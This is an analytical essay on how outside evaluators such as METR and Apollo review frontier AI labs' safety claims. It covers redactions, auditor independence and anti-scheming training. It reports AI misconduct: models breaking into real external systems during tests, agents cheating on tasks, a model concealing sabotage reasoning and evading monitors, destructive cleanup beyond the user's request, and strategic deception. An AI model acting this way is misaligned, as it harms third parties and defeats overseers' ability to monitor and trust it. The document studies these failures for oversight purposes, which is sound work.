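### The pilot sabotage report

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report on the risk of sabotage, meaning harmful action a model takes by itself that helps cause a later catastrophe. A model might plant flaws in software, corrupt its successor's training data or copy itself out of the company. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the work as practice for duties the company might later have under its RSP. Karnofsky was one of the main report's four authors, so METR was reviewing a former collaborator's work.

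Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were too unreliable on long, complex tasks to carry out sabotage, could not reliably hide their reasoning on such tasks, and probably had no stable dangerous goals. From August 20, a small METR team read the unredacted draft of Anthropic's report and questioned its staff in a shared Slack channel. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low but disputed parts of Anthropic's argument.

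METR's main objection was that a model might act on bad motives by something like instinct and write nothing about them. Anthropic had reasoned that a model with hidden motives would need to plan in words, which monitors could read. METR thought a model was more likely to act without writing about its motives if training had put pressure on its written reasoning, as happens when a developer rewards or penalizes what a model writes while it thinks.

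On the checklist, Anthropic first indicated that this pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report and later published information about the problem in another model's documentation. Anthropic had been mistaken about how it trained its own model, and it seems unlikely that it would have checked again if nobody outside had asked.

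An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor issues, some of them new, because both sides kept revising their texts. METR could not directly check Anthropic's estimates of the computing used for each model. It also tried to confirm the checklist answers with employees who had not seen them, but managed to interview only one.

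METR also recommended changes to Anthropic's practices, such as keeping better records of incidents and testing its monitors on models deliberately trained to misbehave. It advised the company to avoid putting unnecessary pressure on models' reasoning, and found it "promising" that Anthropic had suggested steps toward this for future models. The review could not have affected the release of Opus 4 or 4.1, because customers were already using both.

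OpenAI ran experiments under its own safety framework to judge the danger of gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download and retrain, and asked METR for advice on them. On October 23, 2025, METR published an account of its recommendations and OpenAI's follow-up. Advice on methods doesn't add safeguards or stop a release, but it can change what a lab knows when it decides whether to release a model. This matters more for models like gpt-oss, because a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

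### A survey of sixteen employees

In February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do an entry-level researcher's job, but it had little solid evidence for this. Its models did so well on most of its autonomy tests that the tests were no longer very informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Its Risk Report that month concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published on May 8, found that the evidence did not adequately support this conclusion.

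Anthropic asked employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 45% would both have chosen it, so the risk could still have been large even if every employee had given that answer.

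Five of the 16 gave a different answer at first. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not contact the people whose answers were reassuring. One of the five never directly answered the question, yet Anthropic wrote that "none of the participants" believed the model met the threshold. METR had no reason to think the company had pressed the five hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

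The survey's wording also leaned toward ruling out the higher risk level. Employees read at the top that the survey was a main input on "ruling out" that level or not, and a table asked them about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR was skeptical of such surveys in general. In a trial it ran in 2025, software developers thought AI tools had sped them up when the tools had slowed them down.

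METR's more important objection was to the argument itself, because a model that can't fully replace researchers might still speed them up enormously. If AI wrote all the code, ran every experiment and analyzed the results while people only chose the direction, progress could become dangerously fast even though AI hadn't fully replaced any researchers.

Still, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion. METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough, and there were no credible reports of the model automating an important field of research. But much of this evidence appeared only after the release, so if the model had been dangerous, people would have found out by using it.

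The review took two months. METR sent Anthropic its list of disagreements on March 25, a draft on April 14 and two final versions on April 27. One version covered the report as it stood. The other allowed for changes METR expected Anthropic to make, which were disclosing that one employee had not directly answered and describing the software improvements as "modest". These changes resolved one significant issue and one minor one, but METR still objected to the survey and the argument. METR recommended reading the version about the original report.

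METR's March review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 had taken a similar course. METR (2026) assessed the public version of February 11 and a revised version it received on March 3, which it expected Anthropic to publish in substantially the same form. These changes were to documents about a model that customers already had. By the time the May review came out, Anthropic also had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

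### Four labs at once

Until 2026, METR dealt with the labs one at a time. For the pilot *Frontier Risk Report*, it assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same month, from February 16 to March 16. All of METR's earlier published partnership evaluations had been with Anthropic or OpenAI.

The companies let METR test internal models, read those models' written reasoning and examine non-public evidence about how the companies controlled their agents. METR gave each company a private report. The companies could decide what non-public evidence METR could disclose, but they had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, which reposts METR's announcement.

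METR assessed the risk of a rogue deployment, in which agents run inside a company without its knowledge or permission. It examined whether agents had the means, motive, and opportunity to start one. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), METR concluded that the agents of early 2026 plausibly had all three for a minimal rogue deployment, but could not have made one highly robust. The evidence included 44 documented incidents of misaligned behavior. The agents had cheated in 16% of their successes on hard tasks.

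METR did not cover indirect ways AI might undermine human control, so its conclusion applies to only one of several dangers. The conclusion is still more alarming than anything METR had found about a single model in the earlier sabotage reviews, and no single lab could easily have published it about its rivals.

Part of the evidence came from a METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat its monitoring of AI agents. The researcher found weaknesses, but METR (2026) judged that they would be very hard for current models to exploit, because the monitors can read a model's plans as it makes them. Outside testing also found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents, and OpenAI has since widened its coverage (*How we detect frontier model misalignment*, 2026).

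METR has since turned the pilot into three standing proposals, which developers are free to refuse. It wants to examine developers' internal incidents and, as part of that, check whether training might be suppressing signs of worse misalignment. It also wants to study whether a company's agents could get away with causing serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up the company's own research.

### The fourth break-in

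METR's most tangible effect on Anthropic in 2026 may have come from a review that had not started yet. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real outside systems three times during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. Anthropic found the cases by scanning about 141,000 test transcripts.

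The scan had missed a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic's staff found it in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, in a set from other tests with internet access. They then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and Claude found no other cases as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

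Anthropic might have found the missing transcripts eventually, but it had already finished its search and published the results. It looked again because it was preparing to show its records to an outsider. The discovery came too late to prevent the break-in, but Anthropic could notify the victim, and its claim that there were no others was now based on a far more thorough search.

### Agreement for an uncomfortable reason

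In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. METR responded on October 20 with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a fairly light review based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

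METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right. But the reviewers based this mainly on what the models couldn't do, much less on Anthropic's safeguards or its efforts to give the models good values. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

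METR had also relied on the models' limited capabilities a year earlier, when it agreed that Opus 4 was safe enough. This argument weakens as models become more capable. To hold up, Anthropic's case for safety will eventually have to rest on safeguards and training, which the reviewers found unconvincing.

### Is AI speeding up Anthropic's research?

On November 5, METR published two documents about the danger it had raised in May, that AI might greatly speed up research without fully automating it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

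Anthropic's policy defined that threshold partly as a doubling of the pace of AI progress. In August, the company's public report put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that exceeding two overall "seems plausible". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public wording was defensible, but people who saw only the public report could not have known how close the estimate was to the threshold.

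The other document was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 staff and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

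The main public evidence is an index that combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures:

| Measure | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Growth in Anthropic's scores since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other reasonable ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
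| Same comparison with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | Perhaps 80% |

METR said the 80% figure is a guess. On a simple reading, it means Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without the extra help from AI. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the speedup. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human involvement, though researchers at Anthropic saw "signs of life".

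The lower figure for all developers complicates this result, and METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Many of the tests also have clear right answers, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the findings may not apply to messier real-world work. The summary that ran with the AP (2026) story omitted these qualifications and said only that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year before.

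Readers also have to take a lot on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. During the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. The check would have shown whether this division matched the company's public concern about the risks.

METR's access to unreleased models still mattered, because their scores raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The unreleased models' scores made that hard to believe. Mowshowitz also writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so they probably weren't looking for this result.

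Anthropic had estimated the speed-up at 1.5 times or more six weeks earlier, so METR mostly confirmed the company's estimate and made it more precise. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further than the official review and concluded that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". But even if Cotra was right, Anthropic had no general duty to pause under the policy it adopted in February.

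### Documents, safeguards and decisions

These are the changes that followed the reviews and that are visible from outside:

| Review | Document | Safeguard | Training or release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Corrected account of training pressure | Steps suggested for future models | None known |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | Revised draft | None known | None known |
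| Automated research section, May 2026 | Two small corrections expected | None known | None known |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Public report, plus a private one for each lab | None known | None known |
| Transcripts gathered for METR, August 2026 | Fourth break-in disclosed | Much wider search for incidents | None known |
| Misalignment section, October 2026 | None known | None known | None known |
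| Research section and acceleration assessment, November 2026 | New public estimate of Anthropic's pace | None known | None known |
| Outside tests of OpenAI's monitoring, 2026 | OpenAI's account of its monitoring | Wider coverage | None known |

The labs made some concessions. Anthropic's staff spent a good deal of time answering METR's questions, and the company showed METR commercial secrets and let it publish its finding that a section of a Risk Report did not support its conclusion. Few companies would volunteer to do this. But there is no public record of a lab giving up a release or revenue because of what METR found.

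Without METR, Anthropic would probably not have corrected its account of training pressure or found the fourth break-in when it did. METR's influence on the labs' other actions is harder to separate from their own plans. Anthropic was already writing risk reports as practice for its policy, and in September, two months before METR published its estimate, its chief executive had called on the industry to slow down. OpenAI had its own reasons to monitor its agents more closely, though outside testers gave it specific problems to work on.

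The labs have kept cooperating with METR so far, even after criticism. After METR's critical review in May, Anthropic gave it far more access in August. METR has also become more critical as it has seen more, the opposite of what we would expect if the labs had co-opted it. But its findings have not yet given a lab a strong reason to hold back a model that rivals were about to match, which would be the hardest case.

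The reviews have probably reduced the risk a little, mostly through better monitoring. They have done more to show people outside the labs how weak some of the reassurance is. In October, METR thought Anthropic's models were safe largely because they weren't capable enough to be dangerous. Two weeks later, it estimated that Anthropic was making them more capable about twice as fast as before.

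## Who chooses, pays and limits the outside reviewers

METR's reviews grew more critical as its access grew, so its published findings give no sign that the labs had co-opted it. But a lab has to agree to a review before there are findings to publish, and it can often refuse requests and cut what it considers confidential. The terms of access are easier to check than anyone's motives, and they show how much of this a lab controls.

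### Free reviews and free tokens

METR takes no payment for its reviews, but labs give it free use of their models, which they normally charge for by the token (a short piece of text that a model reads or writes). METR discloses that the companies it has worked with "have also provided access and tokens", which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR refuses cash from the labs but accepts tokens, their main product. Gyges thinks these tokens are worth millions of dollars, so refusing cash doesn't make METR independent. Gyges also reports that the main funders of Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient funded the center that METR grew out of, as well as a program at the think tank RAND that recently gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects everyone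 understood that Coefficient's money would reach METR through RAND, but admits having no proof.

METR's dependence on the labs for access is probably a bigger weakness than its funding. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could buy a lot of tokens if the labs stopped giving them away. But only the lab can provide the training records of an unreleased model or time with the people who trained it, and Gyges points out that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

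METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees, and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated people at a client would normally have to step aside, and Gyges doubts that METR would meet that standard. Gyges may well be right, given how small the field is, but these ties aren't evidence that anyone softened a finding. Gyges's simplest objection is that METR had about 35 employees, while Anthropic had thousands.

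### What METR conceded in the 2026 pilot

The best evidence of softening comes from METR itself. METR says in a footnote to the summary of its *Frontier Risk Report* that its work relies on strong working relationships with the labs, and that this affected both the design of the pilot and smaller decisions along the way.

Each company could leave the pilot at any point before it approved the release of its non-public information, and METR would not have told anyone. Readers of the public report therefore can't tell whether only the four named companies took part or whether another joined, disliked its private report and left.

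The companies could also remove or anonymize non-public information about themselves. METR disclosed a redaction only when it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions, and it acknowledges that some interesting supporting details were removed without disclosure. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that weren't very relevant and that it couldn't solidly defend, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

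Leaving out a weak claim is often good practice anyway. Avoiding comparisons was a bigger concession, because a lab that looks worse than its rivals has a reason to improve. METR stands by its conclusions, and there is no reason to think they were wrong. But it gave up some of its power to embarrass labs in order to keep them involved. This is a mild form of co-option, and outsiders know about it only because METR disclosed it.

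The terms were still better than earlier ones. METR previously had to submit some evaluation reports to companies for approval. In the pilot, it sent the companies a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, but didn't need their approval.

### The evidence Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's November study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. METR had the right to disclose any redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing information. At the top of the page, METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

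Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he said Anthropic had commercial reasons to keep the details private and that rivals could use them to speed up their own research, Brinsa reports.

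This is a better reason for secrecy than most companies have. The study was about how Anthropic had sped up its research, so a full version might have helped competitors do the same, and people who fear a race shouldn't want that published. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same reason, and outsiders can't tell which motive is the real one. METR did not endorse the reasoning, and warned that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

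Ajeya Cotra had argued against this kind of reliance six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), which gave her own views and not METR's. She thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" or "auditing" safety claims, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and most of the labs' claims are too vague to prove or disprove. She would rather see reviewers investigate open questions and publish as much of the evidence as they can, as scientists do.

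Cotra expects labs to learn from one another this way, since legal and social barriers make it hard for competitors to share details in private. Scientists outside the industry could also help set standards. A catastrophe would harm them too, but they gain much less than lab employees from moving fast. Readers could judge the reviewers as well, so a lab would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one.

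The last point matters most for co-option, because if reviewers publish only their verdicts, readers may be unable to tell a captured reviewer from an honest one. Cotra cites METR's August report on how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as close to the ideal. She thinks anyone who reads that report carefully can interpret it about as well as she can, which is not true of the November study.

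Cotra accepts that labs will need some redactions. Her argument is strongest for information about monitoring and alignment training, which could make rivals safer without making them much faster. Anthropic's argument is strongest for information about research methods, which the November study covered. But the contract gave Anthropic the same power over both kinds of information, and there was no neutral party to decide which redactions were justified.

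### Desks inside the labs

During the slowdown pledges of September 2026, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. On September 29, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which included a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord was voluntary and carried no penalty.

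Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that a six-person METR team had started work under the new arrangement. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, stresses that Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes. Five days after the announcement, METR published a review of Anthropic's misalignment case. Anthropic did have a veto over that review but didn't use it.

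According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the METR team has company equipment, a workspace and much the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can require redactions only in categories of sensitive information defined beforehand, whereas in November it had the right to cut anything non-public. But Anthropic also decides whether a given fact belongs in a category, so it could weaken the limit by reading the categories broadly.

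Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological threats, and with the consulting firm Accenture. By Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is an awkward fit for these criteria. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards.

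Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic will pay for this work directly. Accenture also has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic concedes that pooled or government funding would be better but says neither exists yet. It has promised to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators. Accenture is large enough to survive losing the contract, but it depends on Claude Code for its own work and so has plenty of reasons to keep Anthropic happy. METR's free tokens look like a minor incentive by comparison.

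On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, the research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, liked the choices but thought the access fell well short of Altman's promise. Goodfire's main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers, and OpenAI reportedly considered buying the company for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down. To Mowshowitz this looks a lot like contract work. METR, by contrast, can set its own priorities when it looks for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

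Under Apollo's published terms, six of its people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

Another clause bars Apollo from publishing what it learns from OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a training run had rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes, Apollo would have to find this in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it before publishing it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited the conclusions, but not what the engineer said. A decent argument for the rule is that employees get things wrong, as Anthropic's did about their own model's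 training in 2025. But the rule also lets OpenAI keep the most candid evidence unpublished when Apollo can't establish it independently.

### Auditors by New Year's Eve

The September accord set no deadlines. In early December, its six signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed to some deadlines with the White House, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. By January 31, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The pledges are still voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

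This is real progress for some of the six, such as SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI and was not in METR's pilot. But a company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on December 30 with a friendly firm and showing it very little.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues had described a much stricter kind of audit in *Frontier AI Auditing*, in which auditors check a lab's safety and security claims using deep, secure access to non-public information. They propose four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checking that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. They also want auditors to be independent of the companies, which should not be able to shape an audit's scope or suppress its findings.

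METR's work at Anthropic comes closest to the standard on access. It partly meets the standard on publication, since Anthropic can't suppress a conclusion but can remove most of the evidence behind it. It does worse on scope. Brinsa reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests during the November study, and Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power. The study wouldn't have reliably caught a lab that set out to deceive, because METR worked from records and interviews that Anthropic provided. The December deadlines don't commit the companies to any of the four levels.

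### Alfour's case against evaluators

Gabriel Alfour thinks that evaluation does more harm than good, so better contracts would not satisfy him. He advises ControlAI, which campaigns for lawmakers to act on the risk of extinction from superintelligence, and he recommends it as a better use of evaluators' time and money. He discloses this stake in the argument. He accuses METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute of relying on rules that don't exist, reversing the burden of proof, and claiming an independence they don't have.

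Alfour thinks evaluations make sense only if someone has to act on a bad result, and that nobody does. He knows of no outside evaluation that has blocked, postponed or constrained a model before its release, and the public record of METR's reviews contains no counterexample. One commenter on his essay objected that the EU, California, New York, Texas and South Korea do have regulations, and that evaluators had often helped get such laws passed. This is true, but the American laws mostly require disclosure. Other commenters replied, more convincingly, that legislators find it hard to require an audit before anyone knows how to conduct one. If competent evaluators already exist, a law only has to make labs use them. Karnofsky made the same observation about safety policies. Until such a law passes, though, Alfour is right that a lab can ignore a bad result.

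Because leading AI experts warned of human extinction in a 2023 statement, he thinks companies should have to prove that their research won't kill everyone before they continue it. He objects that evaluators instead let companies continue until an outsider shows that a particular model is dangerous, while admitting that no test can show a model to be safe. A commenter answered that without regulation, companies can already do as they like, so people who want rules have to make the case for them. The commenter pointed to American drug companies, which by 1962 had to prove a drug safe and effective before selling it, but only after decades of weaker rules and a public disaster.

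In its Risk Reports, Anthropic has to argue that the risk from its models is low, and METR looks for flaws in the argument, so the company formally bears the burden of proof. In May, METR found that the evidence in one section didn't support that section's conclusion. The model had already been on sale for three months, and it stayed on sale. Placing the burden of proof on the company makes little difference if failing to meet it has no consequences.

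One commenter who sympathized with Alfour added that even accurate reassurance can do harm, because an official who hears that a model can't yet cause a catastrophe may lose interest and later regret it.

Alfour reports that insiders have told him they can't criticize the labs in public without losing access. He also points to career ties. METR's chief executive used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, and two of Apollo's founders left for Goodfire.

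Commenters replied that expertise is scarce and that financial regulators also hire from Wall Street, so it would be fairer to judge evaluators by their decisions. METR does fairly well by that standard, since it criticized Anthropic publicly in May and had far more access by August. That is hard to reconcile with what insiders told Alfour, though a smaller evaluator might have more to fear. His complaint about incentives is harder to dismiss, given what METR wrote about its own pilot.

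Another commenter worried less about individual friendships than about evaluators and lab staff sharing a social circle and its assumptions, and wanted at least some evaluators from outside it. So far Anthropic has not announced an evaluator that is clearly free of both social ties to the labs and payment from Anthropic. Anthropic pays Accenture, which is outside the circle, while METR takes no fee but has staff with friends at the labs.

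### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on whether such terms matter comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The state required plants that could pollute heavily to have a yearly audit by a private firm, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system. They picked about half of 473 plants at random and changed four things:

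1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, so they no longer depended on the plants for money.
3. Independent technical staff went back to some of the plants and repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, when the true share was 59%. A suspicious number of readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the false reports under the old system were not just the work of a few dishonest firms.

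The plants also cut emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old rules, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. The reduction was modest, but the American chemical industry's audits were never shown to have achieved as much.

The AI arrangements of late 2026 meet few of Gujarat's conditions:

| Gujarat | AI labs |
|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors | No. Labs choose their reviewers or agree to a reviewer's proposal |
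| Payment from a central fund | Partly. Donors pay for METR's work, but Anthropic pays Accenture |
| Repeat measurements by a second team | No routine re-checks, and redactions make informal ones harder |
| Higher pay for accuracy | None known |
| A numerical limit to measure against | None that the industry shares |
| A regulator that could punish violators | None tied to the reviews |

The first four rows list the changes the researchers made, and the last two list conditions that already applied to every plant. They made the changes together, so the results can't show how much each contributed. METR meets part of one condition, and nobody knows whether that brings a quarter of the benefit or almost none.

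Some of the changes would be hard to copy. Repeating METR's November study would take months and require the same confidential records, whereas a second team can remeasure a chimney's emissions in an afternoon. There are also far fewer qualified AI evaluators than pollution auditors, so assigning them at random would make little difference at first. A central fund would be easier to set up, and Anthropic says it wants one. The companies that signed the accord could pay into it in proportion to their spending on computing power, and someone other than the labs could pick the reviewer.

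It is less clear that more honest reviews would change what the labs do. In Gujarat, an honest pollution reading could lead the regulator to order a plant to close. The regulator tended to pursue the most extreme violators, and those plants cut their pollution most. AI reviewers with the same independence, but no regulator with similar power to act on their findings, would probably write better reports about models that the labs released anyway.

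## Shared test software and joint experiments

An outside review takes up a lab's staff time and exposes some of its secrets. Some safety organizations instead offer labs something useful, such as free software for testing models or help with an experiment. Karnofsky expects labs to adopt safety measures that require little sacrifice. If he is right, they will probably accept these offers. The UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research have both tried this approach.

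### A free toolkit for tests

The institute released Inspect in May 2024 to let different groups test models in a consistent way. According to the UK AI Security Institute's guide, a test in Inspect has three parts:

1. The dataset is a list of questions or tasks, usually with the right answers or notes on how to grade them.
2. The solver is the procedure that gets an answer out of the model. It can be a single request, or an agent that uses tools over many turns.
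3. The scorer grades the answer, either by comparing text or by asking a model to judge it.

In one example, the UK AI Security Institute tests whether a model can work out what people believe. A question might ask where a man will look for his gloves if someone moved them while he was out. The solver prompts the model to reason step by step, answer, and then criticize its own answer. A model grades the answers because correct ones can be worded in many ways.

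The UK AI Security Institute runs many of its own tests in Inspect, according to its *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. Apollo Research adopted Inspect in November 2024. Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* introduced a library of dozens of ready-made tests that the institute built with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. The library is still growing, and the institute released *inspect-evals 0.30.0* on November 23, 2026.

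The labs may not have been Inspect's main audience. At the launch, the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, hoped it would be a building block for "AI safety institutes, research organisations and academia", according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute launches evaluations platform*. But six months later, OpenUK's *Case Study* (2024) included frontier labs among the intended collaborators.

There is no public example of a lab delaying or changing a model because of a test it ran in Inspect. This is only weak evidence that none has, since a lab can download free software without telling anyone, and a researcher who found a problem would probably credit the test rather than the toolkit. But labs could already test their own models, so Inspect mostly saves them engineering time, like the free test that Labs B and C adopted in the hypothetical case.

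Inspect has probably done more for outside testers. A small group can use it without first building its own test software, and a second group can rerun the same test on the same model. Shared software therefore makes it easier for outside testers to repeat measurements, as was done in Gujarat, though it can't give them access to unreleased models.

### Testing by agreement

The institute also tests labs' models under voluntary agreements that let its staff use a model, sometimes before release, and tell the lab what they find. The agreements don't give the institute the power to require access to a model or stop a release.

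The institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from July 2026. In 76% of the cases in which the model actively continued an act of sabotage, it reasoned about the sabotage without disclosing it, Forkast reported. It also took more sophisticated steps to avoid monitoring than its predecessor, GPT-5.5. OpenAI's documentation described similar conduct, including a run in which the model did destructive cleanup on three virtual machines that the user had not named.

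Apollo Research tested the same model and found no evidence that its risk of catastrophic scheming was substantially higher than that of the comparison models (*Scheming research*). The two results are compatible, since a model can hide its misconduct better and still be unable to cause a catastrophe. But neither tester had the power to block the model's release.

Apollo's record with Anthropic is similar. In May 2025 Apollo found that an early version of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. Anthropic still had time to change the model before release, though Apollo's list of findings doesn't show whether those findings led Anthropic to do so. In February 2026 Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic released the model without one.

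OpenAI paused internal deployment of a model built for long-running tasks after a series of incidents, then turned the failures into new tests. It found that improving the model's results on those tests led to safer behavior in use. The tests had the advantage of drawing on records of OpenAI's own agents at work, which no outside group could easily supply.

### Training models not to hide things

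Apollo has influenced OpenAI's research more visibly than its releases. In 2024 Apollo reported that OpenAI's o1 could scheme, that is, secretly pursue a goal its developers had not intended. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, recalled in The Cognitive Revolution's *Can We Stop AI Deception?* that OpenAI then contacted Apollo and suggested they work together to reduce scheming.

Models at the time were not capable of long, coherent schemes, so the researchers studied covert actions instead. They defined these as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. They used a training method of OpenAI's called deliberative alignment:

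1. They wrote about a page of principles. The first forbade covert actions and strategic deception, and others told the model to refuse or alert a person when it could not comply.
2. They gave the model tasks with the principles in view, and kept the attempts in which it acted openly and cited the principles as its reason.
3. They trained the model on those attempts with the principles removed, so that it would learn to recall them by itself.
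4. They had it practice on similar tasks and rewarded only its actions, ignoring what it wrote while reasoning.

The training covered one narrow kind of misconduct. The model got a task and a rule, and could finish the task only by secretly breaking the rule. The researchers rewarded it for declining. A model could have scored perfectly by refusing everything, so they mixed in tasks that looked almost identical but had an honest solution.

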